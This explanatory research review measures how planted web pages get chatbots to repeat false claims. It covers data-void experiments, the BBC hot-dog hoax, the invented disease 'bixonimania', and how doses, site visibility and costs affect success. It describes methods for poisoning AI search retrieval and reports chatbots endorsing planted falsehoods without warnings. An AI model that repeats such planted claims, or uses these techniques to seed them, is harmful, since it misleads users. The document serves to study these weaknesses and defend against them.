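# How much planted content it takes to change a chatbot's answer about an established fact, compared with filling a gap on the web

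## What counts as changing a chatbot's answer, and where can planted content get in?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a neural network that learned to predict text from an enormous amount of writing. It can answer a question from what it learned in training, or it can search the web first and answer from the pages it finds. Much of the material it uses in both cases comes from the open web, where anyone can publish. Planted content is false or invented text that someone publishes so that an AI system will pick it up. Marketers plant it to get a product recommended, propagandists plant it to get a story repeated, and researchers plant harmless inventions to test how easily it works. How much planted content it takes should depend on how much reliable writing about the subject already exists. There is none about a made-up food supplement, for example,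 but thousands of pages mention a well-known treaty by name.

### Answering from training alone

Companies collect training text in bulk. According to the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic trained the model on public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models. Its crawler, ClaudeBot, visits public websites, and Anthropic removes duplicates and filters the material with classifiers. The model's knowledge stops in June 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among the sources and puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

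In the training route, the model learns from a planted page that a crawler collected before the cutoff and that survived filtering. This route is slow because nothing changes until the company trains a new model, but the page can then affect answers even when the chatbot doesn't search the web.

A model's prior is the answer it gives without retrieved pages, together with how strongly it favours that answer. On common knowledge, the prior is very accurate. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, asked five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions with widely known answers. With search switched off, the models answered between 98.5% and 99.5% of them correctly.

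### Answering with a web search

On the retrieval route, planted content reaches the answer through a search that the chatbot runs while answering. The chatbot rarely searches for the user's exact words. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein. ChatGPT might turn this into a short string of keywords with a year at the end, then send narrower queries after getting the first results. Google describes a variant called query fan-out, in which the model issues several related queries at once. A question about a weedy lawn may trigger separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free weeding and prevention. These searches can return only pages already in Google's index.

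The next step is selecting which pages to use. In the pipeline described by Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, a reranker scores the candidate pages for relevance and credibility, and the language model writes a cited answer from the passages that remain. Perplexity's Sonar visits about ten relevant pages per question and cites three or four, according to *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025). The citations don't show everything that shaped an answer, because some claims rest on search results that the chatbot does not cite, as Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*.

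None of this happens unless the chatbot searches, and products differ widely in how often they do. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 user prompts to several models, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. The kind of question matters as much as the product. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each searched for only 2 of the 200 common-knowledge questions, but for 90–92% of the questions about news from after their training. Part of that contrast came from wording, since 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", compared with only one of the common-knowledge questions. Even so, a chatbot asked about a fact that everybody knows may never open a planted page.

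For fresh news, by contrast, the retrieved pages supply much of the chatbot's answer, right or wrong. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that chatbots answered 89–97% of news questions correctly with search on and 51–61% with it off. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%.

### From the data void to the established fact

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018, when the concern was search engines. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to search terms for which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". When good pages are missing, a search engine tends to return poor ones. The idea also applies to chatbots that search the web, and *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) adds that a chatbot can make the problem harder to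 notice. On a page of search results, the reader can see an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums with no reputable source, but a fluent answer hides this.

Prior coverage, the amount and quality of material already on the web about a matter, is a scale with the data void at its low end. Golebiewski and boyd describe a long tail running from "basketball", with practically endless results, down to a random string of letters with none. Three cases mark out the range:

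- **An invented term.** Guerra and colleagues made up "algorithmic sanctuary zones", supposedly spaces where sensors, tracking and algorithmic decisions are switched off. A page that defines such a term has next to nothing to compete with.
- **A thinly covered event.** Hardly anyone searched for Sutherland Springs, a place in Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit had tied the gunman's name to the left-wing label "Antifa" and pushed the claim onto the front page of search results. Debunking articles followed.
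- **A textbook fact.** Pathirage and Srijomkwan give the example of the international agreement that regulates trade in conventional arms. Reliable sources agree on it, and any capable model can name it unaided.

A query can move along the scale within hours or days, as happened with Sutherland Springs. A void can also depend on phrasing, since an oddly worded query may find no coverage of a fact that is well documented under its usual name.

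A fact is most firmly established when many independent reliable sources support it and the model answers correctly without searching. These conditions usually occur together, because so much of the training text comes from the web, but a fact can meet one without the other. One of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's news questions, based on a single day's market report from New Delhi in November 2025, asked which precious metal's price had dropped by a stated number of rupees. Even if many newspapers printed the price, a model trained before that day has no learned answer for planted content to override.

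Liu and colleagues put a number on the low end of the scale. Before publishing anything about an invented topic *t*, they asked *N* = 10 AI-search platforms about it and computed its prior knowledge density:

PKD(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *S*ᵢ(*t*)

Here *S*ᵢ(*t*) is 1 if platform *i* returns at least one factual claim specific to the topic, and 0 otherwise. They required a value below 0.05, which with ten platforms means that none returned such a claim. The measure works well as a test for a void. It would be much less useful at higher values, because a small town with a handful of web pages could score 1.0, the same as the boiling point of water.

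### Citation, uptake and endorsement

Saying a chatbot "fell for" a planted page can mean that its answer links to the page (citation), repeats the page's content (uptake), or asserts the page's false claim as true (endorsement). *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) similarly distinguishes how often a platform selects a page as a source from how much the page influences the answer.

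Which outcome a study counts makes a large difference to its headline rate.

| Study | Answers examined | Citation | Uptake | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guerra and colleagues | 504, on 56 data voids with one planted page each | 30.0% | 29.6% | 21.6% (no warning attached) |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,004, after 27 planted articles on three topics | 17.5% | 7.5% | not measured |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416, to prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims | 8% | not measured | 5% |

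Guerra and colleagues report a success rate of 31%, counting any answer that cites, uses or merely lists the planted page. Of the 149 answers that contained planted material, 40 included a warning or hedge, such as a note that the claim was unverified. Removing those leaves 109 of the 504 answers, or about 22%. This is the closest figure to endorsement in their data, though an answer can lack a warning without asserting the claim outright.

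Liu and colleagues placed markers, which were distinctive phrases or numbers, in their articles and nowhere else so they could detect when a chatbot's answer used the planted text. Answers linked to the articles more than twice as often as they contained a marker, so counting links alone would have overstated how much of the planted text reached the answers.

The third study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* by Alyukov and colleagues, distinguished between chatbot answers that referred to the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, and answers that supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers referred to a Pravda site, but only four used the link to support a false claim. Most of the others called the claim unverified, tied it to known disinformation or presented it as one of several conflicting reports. In total, 21 answers supported a false claim, 17 of them without using a Pravda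 link to do so.

### The hurdles as a product

A page on the retrieval route has to clear each step before the next one matters. As Guerra and colleagues note, a chatbot cannot list, cite or use a page that it has not retrieved. For a single planted page, the chance that it produces a false answer is therefore a product:

**P(false answer) = P(retrieved) × P(selected, given retrieved) × P(endorsed, given selected)**

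A page is "selected" here if the system uses it to write the answer, whether or not the answer links to it. The first factor includes the chance that the chatbot searches at all.

The void experiment, which used pages about invented matters, gives rough sizes for these factors. If uptake is a fair sign of selection, the product of the first two factors was 0.296. Of the answers that used a planted page, 73.2% carried no warning, and 0.296 × 0.732 gives the 21.6% in the table. Most of the failures came before endorsement.

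Prior coverage should lower every factor:

- **Retrieval.** A well-known fact is less likely to trigger a search. If it does, the planted page must outrank a great many reliable pages for a small number of places.
- **Selection.** The reranker has better candidates to choose from, and credibility is one of the things it scores.
- **Endorsement.** The planted page now meets a knowledge conflict, a clash between a retrieved page and the model's prior or between two retrieved pages. In a void there is nothing for it to clash with.

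Modest effects would compound. If coverage only halved each of the three factors, the false-answer rate would drop to an eighth, from 21.6% to 2.7%. This drop is calculated, not measured, and the three effects may not be equal.

More planted pages can offset some of this. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a coordinated set of pages might improve the odds of retrieval and make the claim look corroborated. But extra pages have no effect through search when the chatbot doesn't search. If it searches on 1% of questions about an established fact, as two of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's models did, planted pages can cause false answers through search to at most 1% of those questions, no matter how many pages there are. For a product that searches as readily as Claude Sonnet 4.6, the limit could be far higher, and users can always turn search on themselves.

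The product leaves out false answers that do not come from the page, such as those caused by the model's own mistakes or by the training route. In *From Prompt to Recommendation*, Tannenbaum (2026) addresses a similar problem by modeling a brand's chance of being mentioned as a chain of conditional stages, with a separate path for answers without search. Tannenbaum works for Aiso Boost, whose business is brand visibility in AI answers, and studied brand mentions rather than false claims, so the structure applies here better than the numbers do. For a page to change an answer through the training route, a crawler must collect it, the filters must keep it, and training must shift a prior supported by all the accurate text on the subject.

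### Units for "how much"

The simplest measure is the dose, the number of planted pages or training documents that support one false claim. Guerra and colleagues planted one page per void. When a chatbot retrieves pages to answer a question, the share that are planted may matter more than the number, because one false page is all of the evidence if the search finds nothing else, but a tenth of it if the search also finds nine accurate pages.

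Planted text in training data can be measured by the number of documents or by their share of the text. A 1,000-token document is at most one ten-billionth of a collection of more than 10 trillion tokens. Experiments have to establish which measure determines the effect, because bigger training sets would offer protection only if the share matters.

Money matters in both routes. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic and received 13 public posts within half an hour. Within another hour, one platform was citing one of the posts and including its markers in the answer. Unlike a page count, a price includes the cost of getting a page somewhere visible, but it changes with the market and does little to explain why a page succeeded.

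The open question is how the dose needed to change a chatbot's answer about an established fact compares with the dose needed to fill a data void. Each dose is the smallest at which the chatbot endorses the false claim in, say, half of its answers. The comparison should use the same chatbot, route and kind of false claim, with topic, wording and hosting as alike as possible. Guerra and colleagues leave this comparison to future work. The ratio of the two doses may differ between the two routes, and on the retrieval route it may have no finite value for a chatbot that answers the question about the established fact without searching.

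## How much content does it take to fill a gap on the web?

A single page is sometimes enough. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, one planted page per gap got into 31% of answers. A BBC reporter filled a gap with one blog post about hot dogs, and a medical researcher in Sweden filled another with two blog posts and two joke papers about an eye disease. All of these tests also had failures, which help show what matters besides the number of pages.

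### Fifty-six invented voids

Two members of Guerra's team invented 90 claims about business, health, law, politics and technology. The others rejected claims that might do harm, overlapped with a current controversy or turned out to have real coverage, which left 56. To check how much coverage existed, they asked ChatGPT-5.2 for everything it could find on the subject and generally kept the claim if a web search returned little or nothing. They then published one page of 700 to 1,000 words for each claim. ChatGPT-5.2 wrote the pages, and two of the researchers checked them. Each page contained a few distinctive markers, such as the name of a nonexistent professor.

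The pages differed in visibility, meaning how easily a search engine would find the host site and treat it as trustworthy. The researchers put 20 high-visibility pages on a site more than six years old that Google indexed automatically. They put 21 medium-visibility pages on new sites that they submitted to Google by hand, and 15 low-visibility pages on new sites that they left for search engines to find.

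The team put the questions to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, each in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical version. All 56 × 3 × 3 = 504 answers were collected on one day, 25 days after the pages went online. The questions were short and always contained the invented term or claim. In one, a visitor to the 2026 Singapore Airshow asks why so many of the small aircraft are red. The experiment therefore covers only users who already have the idea in mind, and not, for example, a parent who asks which supplements are safe for children without naming the fake one.

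Chatbots do not always say that they lack information when the web has nothing on a topic. Before the pages went online, the team tested 23 of the neutral questions on ChatGPT. Seventeen answers said that the thing asked about did not exist, and six connected it to a real concept. Three of those six contained unsupported claims.

### Visibility mattered most

The planted page appeared in 156 of the 504 answers. None of these came from the low-visibility pages. For the other 41 voids the rate was 42.3%, and it varied a good deal between products:

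| Product | High visibility (20 voids) | Medium (21 voids) | Low (15 voids) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |
| All three | 56% | 29% | 0% |

Guerra and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates each factor's effect while adjusting for the others. Its results are odds ratios, which here compare the odds of success (successes divided by failures) at one level of a factor with an average over all its levels. The ratios were 17.5 for high visibility, 3.43 for medium and 0.02 for low. No low-visibility page succeeded, which pulls the average down and makes the other two ratios very large. Dividing the high ratio by the medium one gives a comparison that is less affected by the low group, and it shows that the odds for a high-visibility page were about five times those for a medium one.

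This fits the chain of steps on the retrieval route. Google says in its spam policies that it generally presumes a new page matches the quality of other pages on the same domain, so a new page on an established site starts with an advantage regardless of its own quality. The experiment doesn't show whether that presumption made the difference, because its visibility levels combine the site's age, wider web presence, hosting and help with indexing. The zero success rate at low visibility also comes from only 15 voids, so the true rate could be as high as about a fifth.

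### Some gaps were easier to fill than others

The 56 voids fall into five kinds, which the team adapted from Golebiewski and boyd's work on search engines. The percentages below come from adding up the results for the individual voids. The odds ratios adjust for visibility and the other factors.

| Kind of void | Example | Voids | Planted page appeared | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red | 10 | 49% | 3.57 |
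| New term | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones" | 11 | 33% | 1.19 |
| Outdated term | "Heart balm actions", an old type of lawsuit, given a new meaning | 12 | 29% | 1.10 |
| Reworded concept | Two-factor authentication as "dual proof login shielding" | 12 | 27% | 0.74 |
| Loaded conspiracy question | Why are governments using 5G towers to push people to rural areas? | 11 | 19% | 0.29 |

Only the first and last kinds differed reliably from the average. Guerra and colleagues hypothesize that breaking news benefits from being recent and linked to a real event, while a loaded question may trigger the chatbot's safeguards, but their experiment did not test these explanations. The breaking-news result shows that a gap can exist inside a story with real coverage. The Singapore Airshow had websites and reporters, but nobody had written about the color of the small aircraft.

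Even within these groups, results varied widely by topic. After the model accounted for visibility, kind of void and the other factors, nearly 37% of the remaining variation was between individual voids. All nine answers about green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi cited the planted page. None of the nine about the 5G towers did, nor did any of the nine about a supposed revival of infrared transfer between phones, although both of those pages were also on the high-visibility site. Eight of the 41 pages with medium or high visibility never appeared, and the researchers don't know why.

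Another test used a void inside a heavily covered story, the Epstein files, to see whether the coverage would make a difference. The invented claim concerned an acrylic-nails company. Planted content appeared in one answer out of nine (11.1%), compared with 49% for breaking news as a whole. This is weak evidence that the surrounding coverage offered protection, because another medium-visibility page in the same group, about a fictional plastic and a meeting of the International Renewable Energy Agency, also appeared in one answer out of nine. One success in nine independent trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to nearly 50%, and these nine were not independent, because they all concerned the same page. The test also did not involve an established fact, since reporters had written a great deal about Epstein but no reliable page covered the nails claim.

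### What made little difference

Marketers put a lot of effort into writing pages that AI systems will cite. To test whether this helps, the team gave 46 of the pages five features that had been associated with more frequent retrieval or citation in a preliminary test on other questions. The remaining 10 pages had none of these features. In the voids, the features made no detectable difference (odds ratio 0.91). An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter, ruled out a doubling or halving of the odds. The features may matter little in a void because they help a page beat its rivals, and a void has hardly any. With only 10 pages lacking the features, the experiment could have missed a smaller effect.

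The choice of chatbot made no clear difference either. Gemini's overall rate was 33%, and the other two had 30% each. But Gemini used high-visibility pages about five times as often as medium-visibility ones, while ChatGPT used both at similar rates. The statistical model cannot detect this difference because it has only one overall effect per product. For someone asking about a page on an obscure new site, the choice of product may therefore matter more than the null result suggests.

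The rate was 34% for excited questions, 31% for neutral ones and 28% for skeptical ones. These differences are small and in the expected direction, but could be due to chance. In a follow-up, the researchers added more of each page's vocabulary to the neutral question, and the rate rose from 31% to 39%.

These rates overstate how often answers endorsed the planted content, because they also count bare links and answers with warnings. Only seven of the 156 successes were bare links in the list of sources, but 26.8% of the answers that cited or used planted content warned that it might be wrong. Answers to skeptical questions were nearly as likely to include planted content as answers to neutral ones, but when they did, 41% carried a warning, compared with 16% for neutral questions. Planted content appeared without a warning in 25% of all answers to neutral questions and 15% of all answers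 to skeptical ones.

### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website. The article ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist, and put Germain first. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Every word is a lie." The article had almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's search data for the topic is a flat line.

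Within 24 hours, Gemini, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Futurism's *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* credits Claude for this, while Gizmodo says it may just have been slower to pick up the article. Claude's answer would have been the same whether it never retrieved the article or retrieved it and judged it false.

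Some answers mentioned that the ranking might be a joke. Germain then edited the article to say it wasn't, and according to Futurism the edit seemed to work. If so, the caveats had depended more on the tone of the page than on any check of the facts, since there was still no evidence on the web that the championship had taken place.

Germain also published an article about invented traffic police officers who excel at hula-hooping. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the interviewer searched Google for the topic during the conversation, and the AI Overview named two of the invented officers and described their routines as real. This was after the BBC had published its story and Germain had contacted the companies.

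The hot-dog answer did change. When Gizmodo asked later, Google's overview stated that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first gave a list of hypothetical champions, then, after more prompting, linked to Germain's article and attributed the information to a single misleading or humorous source. The companies may have intervened, or the chatbots may have found the BBC's account of the hoax, which had filled the gap with accurate coverage. Gizmodo's test doesn't show which happened. The answer about hula-hooping police persisted, which suggests that whatever corrected the hot-dog answer was not a general fix.

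Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article about a later contest in Paris, with herself in first place. Germain told Scientific American that the chatbot still named him as champion, though he could not remember whether it was Google's or ChatGPT. He thought the main reason was that more pages repeated his claim by then: his own article, the BBC story, which called the claim false, and several blog posts. Germain's single article had filled a gap, but Notopoulos's similar article failed to displace his claim, which was also false. This is an anecdote about one question, and the two articles differed in more than the number of competing pages.

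### Google's response

On May 15, 2026, Google edited the opening of its spam policies so that the definition of spam includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Search Engine Land first reported the change in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. According to Gizmodo, the sentence had not previously mentioned AI. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

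eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* connects the edit with the BBC's investigation. Google described it as a clarification, and PPC Land (2026) agrees that the update introduced no new rules.

The policy is probably better suited to campaigns than to single pages. Many of the practices Google lists involve volume or concealment, such as mass-produced pages, purchased links and hidden text. An ordinary-looking article on its author's own site has none of these signs, although the new wording covers it if its purpose was to manipulate an AI answer. Guerra and colleagues similarly point out that technical filters look for suspicious documents or compare independent sources, and that a void offers few independent sources to compare. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) also focuses mainly on the difficulty of enforcing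 the rule at the source.

### An invented disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team published four documents about "bixonimania", an invented eyelid condition supposedly caused by screen use. Two were blog posts and two were papers on a preprint server (a site for studies that have not been peer reviewed). The papers contained many signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the funders included the "Galactic Triad", and at least one of the papers stated that it was made up.

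By April 2024 three chatbots were treating the disease as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match. They did this even though the text they drew on contradicted itself.

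Chatbots brought up bixonimania less readily when users described only their symptoms. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls asking a chatbot about pink eyelids. It first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other known conditions, and mentioned bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and described long hours in front of a screen. Reliable pages about sore eyes are plentiful, and the four documents that supplied the whole answer about bixonimania supplied only the last suggestion when she asked about symptoms.

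Osmanovic Thunström had expected so few mentions to go unnoticed. She attributes the result mainly to training data. But the April answers came at most a few months after the first posts, which is a short time for content to reach a chatbot through training, and a chatbot with web search could have found the documents directly. The accounts of the experiment don't show whether the content came through training or search, or whether one document would have worked as well as four.

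The amount of content about bixonimania later grew without further effort from Osmanovic Thunström. Other researchers cited the fake papers, and an article in a peer-reviewed journal described bixonimania as an emerging condition. She believes this made the chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because the claim now had a more reputable source than the fake papers.

### One page, under favorable conditions

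The experiments show that a single planted page, the smallest possible dose, can work. Whether one page is enough depends on the standard. If the standard is a false answer without a warning at least half the time, Guerra's overall rate of 22% falls well short. On the high-visibility site, chatbots cited or used the planted page in 53% of answers. If warnings were as common there as elsewhere, about 39% of answers repeated the page's claim without one, still under half. Some voids were much easier targets than the average. In 17 of the 56, the planted page appeared in more than half of the answers, including answers that carried a warning.

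Guerra and colleagues never planted more than one page in a void, so we don't know how many a typical void would need. If medium-visibility pages succeeded independently of each other, a second page would raise the chance that at least one appeared from 29% to about 50%. They probably wouldn't be independent, because the large differences between topics suggest that whatever kept the first page out of an answer would often keep out the second. The calculation also leaves out any gain from pages appearing to corroborate each other. If search engines have found none of the pages, adding more of the same kind may have no effect.

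The outcome also depends on when the chatbot is tested. Germain's article reached the chatbots in less than a day, whereas AI companies' crawlers took ten days to reach Guerra's high-visibility pages. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a publishing experiment in which four search tools cited an invented concept within a week, while posts on other topics mostly failed. Even after three weeks, Guerra's results had not fully settled. Over the last five days of daily testing, 66% to 77% of the voids, depending on the product, gave the same result throughout. A page that fails on one day may therefore succeed a few days later with the same amount of planted content.

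Guerra and colleagues spent only $1,080 on the whole study, or about $19 per void, including the cost of questioning the chatbots. It may be harder to get users to ask the right questions. Nearly all of these successes came from questions that named the invention or described it closely, and someone has to give users a reason to ask them.

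## Does planted content do worse where a topic is already covered?

Planted content probably does worse where a topic is already covered, but the evidence from live systems is thin. In the nearest thing to a direct comparison, Liu and colleagues at Fudan University planted posts about an invented technical concept, an invented keyboard and a much-discussed question about jobs. Over one week, AI-search platforms linked to the concept posts in 129 answers, the keyboard posts in 31 and the jobs posts in 16. Existing coverage would explain why the jobs posts did so badly, but it doesn't obviously explain the keyboard result, because the keyboard was as new to the web as the concept.

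### Three topics on ten platforms

The team first looked at which websites each platform tends to cite. In March 2026 they put 120 questions to ten platforms and recorded 17,211 citations. Four work mainly in English: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and a Google product that, as Southern points out, the paper never specifies. The other six are the Chinese services Doubao, DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao. Each platform's citations were concentrated on a few sites, with its top 20 supplying between 20.5% and 70.8% of them. Many of these sites let anyone with an account post.

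For each platform, the team chose the most-cited site on which a new account could publish. For two of the platforms this was the same site, which left nine sites. In April the team published one article per topic on each site, so every topic had a dose of nine:

- The concept was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", supposedly a way of controlling fuel in weightlessness.
- The product was a split ergonomic keyboard that does not exist.
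- The opinion question was whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The articles backed their answer with a made-up statistic from a nonexistent research firm.

Each article contained markers, such as invented report numbers and percentages. The concept and the keyboard both passed the team's prior-knowledge test for a void. That test would have been pointless for the jobs question, which any chatbot can discuss at length, so the team confirmed only that no answer to it contained the markers. The team also searched the web for the markers. Any marker that appeared later therefore almost certainly came from the planted articles, even on the widely covered jobs question.

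For seven days the team asked every platform the same five questions about each topic.

| Topic | Platforms that cited an article | Citation, after first citation | Uptake, after first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% (129 of 205 answers) | 32.2% (66) |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% (31 of 85) | 4.7% (4) |
| Opinion question | 3 of 10 | 18.8% (16 of 85) | 3.5% (3) |

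These percentages count a platform's answers on a topic only from the day it first cited an article on that topic, which leaves 375 of the 1,004 answers. The other 629 came from platforms that had not yet cited an article on the topic or never did. Over all 1,004 answers, the same 176 answers with citations give a citation rate of 17.5%, and the uptake rate is 7.5%.

Counting from the first citation is a reasonable way to study what happens once a platform has found a page, but it hides much of the difference between topics. It excludes platforms that never cited the planted articles, of which there were seven for the opinion topic and only two for the concept. Counted this way, the concept's citation rate is a little over three times the opinion topic's. Over the whole week, the concept drew eight times as many citing answers. The paper gives no whole-week rate for each topic, but if the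 1,004 answers were spread evenly, the rates were roughly 38% for the concept, 9% for the keyboard and 5% for the opinion topic.

### Was coverage the reason?

Liu and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with an effect of prior coverage, and suggest that existing discussion can dilute planted articles. They do not attribute the pattern to a single cause, because the subject, the amount of competition and the kind of question all changed together. They also do not claim that a publisher can reliably steer any answer it chooses.

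Eight of the ten platforms cited the concept more often than either of the other topics. Wenxin's rate after first citation, for example, was 64% for the concept and 13% for each of the others. DeepSeek cited nothing. Qwen never cited the concept but cited the keyboard in 20 of 35 answers and the opinion articles in 10 of 35, the reverse of what the coverage explanation predicts. It accounted for nearly two-thirds of all citations on those two topics. Competition from other pages about the concept does not explain why Qwen never cited it.

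Coverage explains the keyboard result less easily. Nobody else had written about the keyboard, yet none of the four English-language platforms cited the planted content about it. The questions may be the reason. Those about the concept asked for its definition, its uses and how it compared with alternatives, which a chatbot can hardly answer without a page about it. Those about the keyboard asked which situations it would suit, how it compared and whether to buy it, and a chatbot could answer much of this from the many pages of advice on choosing real keyboards. If so, planted content may do worse wherever the web already answers the question, even if no page mentions the product. The test for a void checked only for pages about the product. But chatbots may also handle shopping questions differently for other reasons, such as a preference for established review sites.

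With only one topic of each type, the result could also be due to the particular topics chosen. The confidence intervals for citation after first citation run from 56% to 69% for the concept and from 12% to 28% for the opinion question, but they cover only the uncertainty about these two topics, not how much the results would differ for another invented concept or another debate.

### Ten more invented topics

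A follow-up by the same team shows how much results vary between invented topics. The team made up ten more topics, published three articles on each, and put three questions per topic to all ten platforms every day for a week, which gave 210 answers per topic. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited an article and 28.8% contained a marker. For nine topics, the citation rate ranged from 22.4% for a smart door latch to 58.1% for a photography project. For the tenth, a scented storage box, it was zero.

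These rates cover the whole week, so they should be compared with the opinion question's 5%. Of the twelve invented topics in the two experiments, only the storage box did worse than that, even though the opinion question had nine articles and each new topic had three. The jobs articles are therefore fairly unlikely to have done badly by chance alone. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the follow-up used the three sites that had worked best in the first experiment.

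The follow-up also gives some support to the idea that products face more competition. Three of the ten topics were consumer goods (the latch, a toy and the storage box), and each had a lower citation rate than any of the other seven. The three averaged 15%, against 40% for the rest. But the rest included an invented snack shop, a soymilk stall and a bookstore, which also belong to crowded categories, so competition from similar things cannot fully explain the difference.

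The storage box seems to have failed because of its name. In the answers the researchers examined, the platforms appeared to have misread the name or rewritten it as something else. A chatbot that rewords a query can therefore find existing pages even when nothing exists under the original name.

### An opinion is not an established fact

The jobs question had plenty of coverage but no agreed answer, so a chatbot could cite an article predicting the end of junior programming jobs as one view among several. Nothing on the web contradicted the made-up statistic either, since nobody had heard of the firm that supposedly produced it. The statistic in effect filled a gap within a well-covered topic.

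Articles giving a false boiling point for water would have to compete for attention, as the jobs articles did, but they would also contradict what the chatbot learned in training. It seems reasonable to expect an established fact to resist planted content better than the jobs question did, but Liu and colleagues did not test one. They measured whether chatbots cited and used the planted articles, but not whether the chatbots endorsed the claims.

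Coverage may also affect how long planted content lasts. The team kept asking the questions for 15 days and deleted all the articles after day 11. The platforms had stopped citing the opinion articles by the next day, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the concept on day 15, perhaps from stored copies. Chatbots could use many other pages to answer a question about jobs, but had nothing to replace the articles about the concept. The keyboard results make this pattern less clear too, since Qwen stopped citing the keyboard and two other platforms then cited it after the deletion.

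### Other comparisons on live chatbots

Nobody else has tested live systems by planting the same kind of claim on both covered and uncovered topics, but a few tests vary coverage less directly.

Bogdan Babiak invented a brand in March 2026 and tracked it on five AI-search products for a month. According to The Searchless Journal's *Can a Fake Brand Win in AI Search?*, 825 prompts produced 15,835 answers, and 96% of the brand's appearances came from questions that included its name. Far fewer came from questions about the general product category. This fits the explanation for the keyboard, because little else on the web mentions the name, while many other pages cover the category. However, the 96% is hard to interpret because it depends on how many prompts named the brand, and the article doesn't include that number. The article's publisher also sells audits of how visible companies are in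 AI answers.

Evidence from real-world fakes comes from Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five shopping questions about 151 brands. Clubic's *Chatbots IA* reports that 9% of the 6,795 answers showed a fake or abandoned website, and that large brands had the problem half as often. Larger brands have more written about them, but they presumably also attract more counterfeiters, which would make the problem more common for them. However, the 9% includes abandoned sites, which are not planted content, and Podqi chose the brands in advance, including some streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy.

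A more useful comparison in the same data keeps the brands constant. Risky sites appeared in 6% of answers about where to buy a brand's goods and 16% of answers about its regional websites. About 40 of the brands had no local store, so for them the regional question was about something that didn't exist, much like a question about an invented product. This suggests that the web can lack information on some topics even for a famous brand. But a request for regional sites probably also produces longer lists of addresses, which would raise the rate regardless of coverage.

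A small amount of reliable coverage may offer little protection against planted content. Makosiewicz (2025), in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, describes inventing a luxury paperweight company and spreading three false stories about it. The company's website explicitly denied the claims. PPC Land reports that the test covered eight AI platforms and 56 questions, and that almost every platform used the false stories anyway. Makosiewicz concluded that the most detailed story wins. But because the company was invented, a chatbot had no independent evidence that its denial deserved more trust than the stories did. A real company has customers, reviewers and reporters whose accounts would support its version.

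### Do more posts bring more citations?

If existing pages crowd out planted ones, someone planting content could respond by publishing more of it. Liu and colleagues tested this by inventing six gadgets and publishing a different number of articles about each on a single website. They then asked all ten platforms five questions about each gadget.

| Articles published | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
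|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, all platforms | 24 | 61 | 65 | 80 | 98 | 128 |
| Citations per article | 24 | 31 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

There were 5.3 times as many citations with 20 articles as with one. More than a third of that increase came with the second article. Citations only doubled between two articles and 20.

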